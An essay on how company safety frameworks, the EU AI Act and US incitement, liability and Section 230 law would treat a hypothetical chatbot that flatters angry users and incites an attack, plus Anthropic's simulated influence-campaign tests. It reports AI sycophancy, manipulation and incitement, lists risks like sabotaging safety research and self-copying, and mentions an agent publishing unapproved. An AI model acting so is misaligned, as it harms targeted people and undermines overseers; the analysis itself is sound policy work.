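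Google's tests should raise an alert before a model reaches the risk threshold. Once a model crosses it, Google can release the model only after building and testing safeguards and writing a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then has to agree. Google also recommends guarding the model's files against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the authorities.

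Google may judge the added risk to be low if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for one company assessing its own contribution, but if every company does this, no single release will seem to add much risk.

The pensions chatbot might never reach the threshold, which concerns how well a model can change people's minds, not how often it tries. A model that persuades one user in ten million to attack an official has not systematically changed anyone's behaviour, and one injured man is unlikely to count as harm at severe scale. Google has added lower "tracked" levels, which cover less extreme harm, for some other risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

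Google also classifies the threshold under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. Some of the safeguards it suggests, such as verifying users and suspending accounts, are useful only against a malicious user. Others, such as safety training and monitoring, would help whether a person or the model started the problem.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

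OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. At the highest risk level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

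Persuasion fits some of these criteria poorly. Human agitators have incited violence for centuries, so the outcome is rarely new, and people can often correct a false belief before it does much damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack on one official falls far below that threshold, even if a model clearly caused it.

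In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it is still learning to measure. He had considered persuasion one of the best things to include in the original framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it in its existing guidelines.

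Mowshowitz's objection looks stronger because, nine days after the change, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their anger. The old framework might not have caught this, since a test of how well a model persuades people can miss a model that merely agrees with them. But most of the measures OpenAI chose instead concern humans who misuse its products, and only the Model Spec directly covers a model that acts unasked.

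In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This framework covers manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The company therefore assesses manipulation where regulators expect it to, but has not restored it to its own list of priorities.

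OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework would not help the director much either. It defines systemic risk as a single incident that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. California's law uses similar figures. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The definition doesn't require human intent, but more than 50 people would have to be killed or seriously injured.

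### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions within a major government. Undermining government decisions is the closest to persuasion, but the report focuses on models that abuse powerful access inside an organisation. The list does not include persuading large numbers of ordinary users. Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe by any other route is low. That may be true, but the argument does not cover an attack on one person.

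Anthropic has tested influence campaigns as a form of misuse. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, by hugobowne, summarises the test from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanied the model. Anthropic gave models the tools to run accounts on a simulated social network, where moderators and opponents could get in their way. In one scenario the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to find a country's social divisions and inflame them with emotional messages. Anthropic used versions with less harm-avoidance training to measure ability rather than willingness. Each model's score is the average share of 70 success criteria it met.

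| Model, with reduced safety training | Voter suppression | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage a network of fake personas by itself. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so that limit may no longer hold. The fully trained version of Mythos Preview refused both tasks from the start and completed almost none of either.

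The second scenario is close to spreading a mass grievance, so the test is good evidence of what a model could do if it tried. The refusals are less informative about the pensions case, because nobody gave that chatbot an order to refuse.

### Between misuse and misalignment

The chatbot is misaligned in the ordinary sense, because it does something its developer never wanted. But companies usually track a more extreme kind of misalignment. Google's lowest level applies to a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A chatbot that has learned to please angry people isn't hiding anything or carrying out a plan. The misuse rules don't fit either, because the users never asked the chatbot to incite them.

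Google and OpenAI both say their frameworks are for extreme risks and their ordinary safety work covers everything else. But that ordinary work may not come with a published commitment to hold back a release. A company could close much of this gap by deciding in advance what rate of unprompted, unsupported accusations would stop it from releasing a new model.

### The European Union

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be to someone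 other than the person manipulated, so the director's injuries would count.

Because an effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that the company intended to cause significant harm, as the Act's preamble confirms. The word "purposefully" is more of an obstacle, since it suggests that somebody chose the techniques. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the word broadly enough to include a system that learned to manipulate people during training, even if nobody intended it to. That interpretation would cover the pensions chatbot, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

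The ban would also miss some incitement. If the chatbot showed the furious man an accurate audit and then recommended violence, a regulator would struggle to argue that the chatbot had impaired his ability to make an informed decision. Even if the chatbot invented a theft, the regulator would need evidence that the lie influenced him, since he already hated the director. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator appears to have fined a chatbot company under the ban yet, so its limits are untested.

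The Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. That chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks these companies must assess. It describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

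"Strategic" suggests a plan, which the pensions chatbot lacks. But the Code also requires companies to consider a model's propensities, including misalignment with human intent, so a conscientious company would look for unprompted manipulation too. Under the Code, a company must also report within ten days if it learns that its model was involved in someone's death, or within fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. A regulator would therefore learn of the attack on the director even if no company had predicted it in its framework.

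OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has only been able to fine companies over these duties since August 2026, so it has had little time to do so.

### Incitement in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much speech that advocates violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish such advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The test therefore requires the speaker to intend lawless action.

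The pensions chatbot would probably meet none of these requirements. The company didn't know about the messages, and courts have no settled way of deciding whether a model intends anything. "Somebody should hurt him" also doesn't specify when, and in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Court protected a protester whose words amounted, at most, to advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time.

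The Brandenburg test's likelihood requirement raises a problem specific to chatbots. If 1 in 10 million recipients complied, each message would be extremely unlikely to cause an attack, but 10 million messages would be expected to cause one. The test suits a speaker in front of a crowd, where a judge can consider one speech and its probable result. It is unclear how a judge would assess the combined effect of 10 million private conversations, all worded differently.

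A single conversation could come closer to meeting the test. If a man writes that he is outside the director's house with a weapon and the chatbot tells him to go ahead, violence is imminent and likely, and intent is the only part of the test that isn't met.

Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports her finding that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Futurism connects this to the idea that speech depends on intent. If that is correct, a chatbot's lack of intent makes a finding of incitement nearly impossible under *Brandenburg*, but it could also remove the constitutional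 protection that makes *Brandenburg* relevant.

There are good arguments against her view. Developers make expressive choices when they train a model, and readers have an interest in receiving information whatever produced it. The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal on the question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). But according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, the companies settled the case in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on it.

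Since January 2026, Texas law has prohibited developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. The intent must be the developer's or deployer's, so a court need not decide what a model can intend. For the same reason, the law would not cover a company whose chatbot incited people by accident. If the company discovered the fault and left the chatbot running, the state could argue that the incitement had become intentional, though knowing about a harm is different from intending it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days after receiving notice to correct a violation.

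### Suing the company

Civil negligence claims do not require intent. The director would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused his injuries. He could also argue that the chatbot was a defective product.

The clearest test of such arguments in a case where a user attacked other people is a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. According to PBS, she argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone when the police might need to investigate a specific plan. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers to questions, using publicly available information (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*).

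In September OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow answered in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion has been reported. A survivor has filed a separate suit, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

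OpenAI has a serious argument in that case. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, and a duty to infer plans from questions would push companies towards reporting huge numbers of harmless users. But the same defence would be much weaker in the pensions case, where the company's own product made the accusation and urged the violence, and the evidence was in the company's records. The company could not claim to have supplied public facts, because the theft was made up. Its best defence would be that its product did not cause the attack, since the attacker had hated the director for months and might have attacked him anyway.

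State governments are also suing. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings. The state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Florida had already opened a criminal investigation. In September a judge returned the civil case to a Florida court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The same month, the attorney general asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them to earlier claims against Meta.

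An order like the one Florida wants would affect far more people than compensation for a single victim. It would also give a judge, or an outside body the judge relied on, great influence over how a company builds its models. Damages are a cruder remedy, but they leave the choice of safeguards to people who understand the system.

### Does platform immunity cover a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. The law does not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", so the victim of a false Facebook post normally has to sue the person who wrote it.

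Reason argues that with a chatbot, the speaker is the chatbot. The widow's complaint in the Florida State case anticipates an immunity defense with a similar argument. News4JAX (2026) reports her claim that OpenAI cannot use the immunity because it created and trained the model and runs it as an active product. A company might answer that a model only recombines other people's writing. Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail where the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it, and cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that humans also build their sentences from words they have already encountered.

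Courts have not settled whether Section 230 immunity covers a platform's use of generative AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, one federal court in California kept the immunity for a site that used generative AI to moderate posts, but has doubted that it covers AI that rewrites advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), victims of a share scam alleged that Meta's AI tools had improved the scammers' advertisements. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, reports that this allegation was enough to overcome the immunity at that stage. In a companion case on the same day, the same judge held that Section 230 protected Meta against a claim that its algorithms had amplified such advertisements. Goldman (2026) compares the two rulings and notes that the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway.

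If other courts distinguish between writing and spreading in this way, a company would have no immunity for accusations its chatbot wrote about the director, but a social network would probably have immunity for recommending an AI agent's article about him.

A ruling on a different subject could make such suits harder to end early. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that in August a federal appeals court barred companies from immediately appealing when a judge denies them Section 230 immunity. Cope criticises the decision because small services may be unable to afford a long case. But it could help somebody in the director's position, because a case that continues is more likely to reach the stage where the company must hand over its chat logs, which may show who first named the target.

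### The accusation itself

The director could sue for defamation even if nobody had attacked him. But American public officials must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, which again requires somebody with a state of mind. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the plaintiff claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI, and says the chatbot told him so. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July the judge declined to disregard this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, because nobody yet fully understood whether such a model could review its own programming. She also left several other novel questions open. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, so this theory may not survive for long.

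The director's simpler option is to tell the company in writing that the accusation is false. If the chatbot then kept repeating it for weeks, the company would find it hard to deny that it knew.

An agent's victim might not know whom to contact. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under the federal law against hacking, a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt comments that the challenge is to work out which person. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, for example, was anonymous. A negligence claim against that operator would be stronger than one against any of the companies whose models the agent used, because the operator let the agent publish without approval, but Shambaugh would first have to find out who the operator is.
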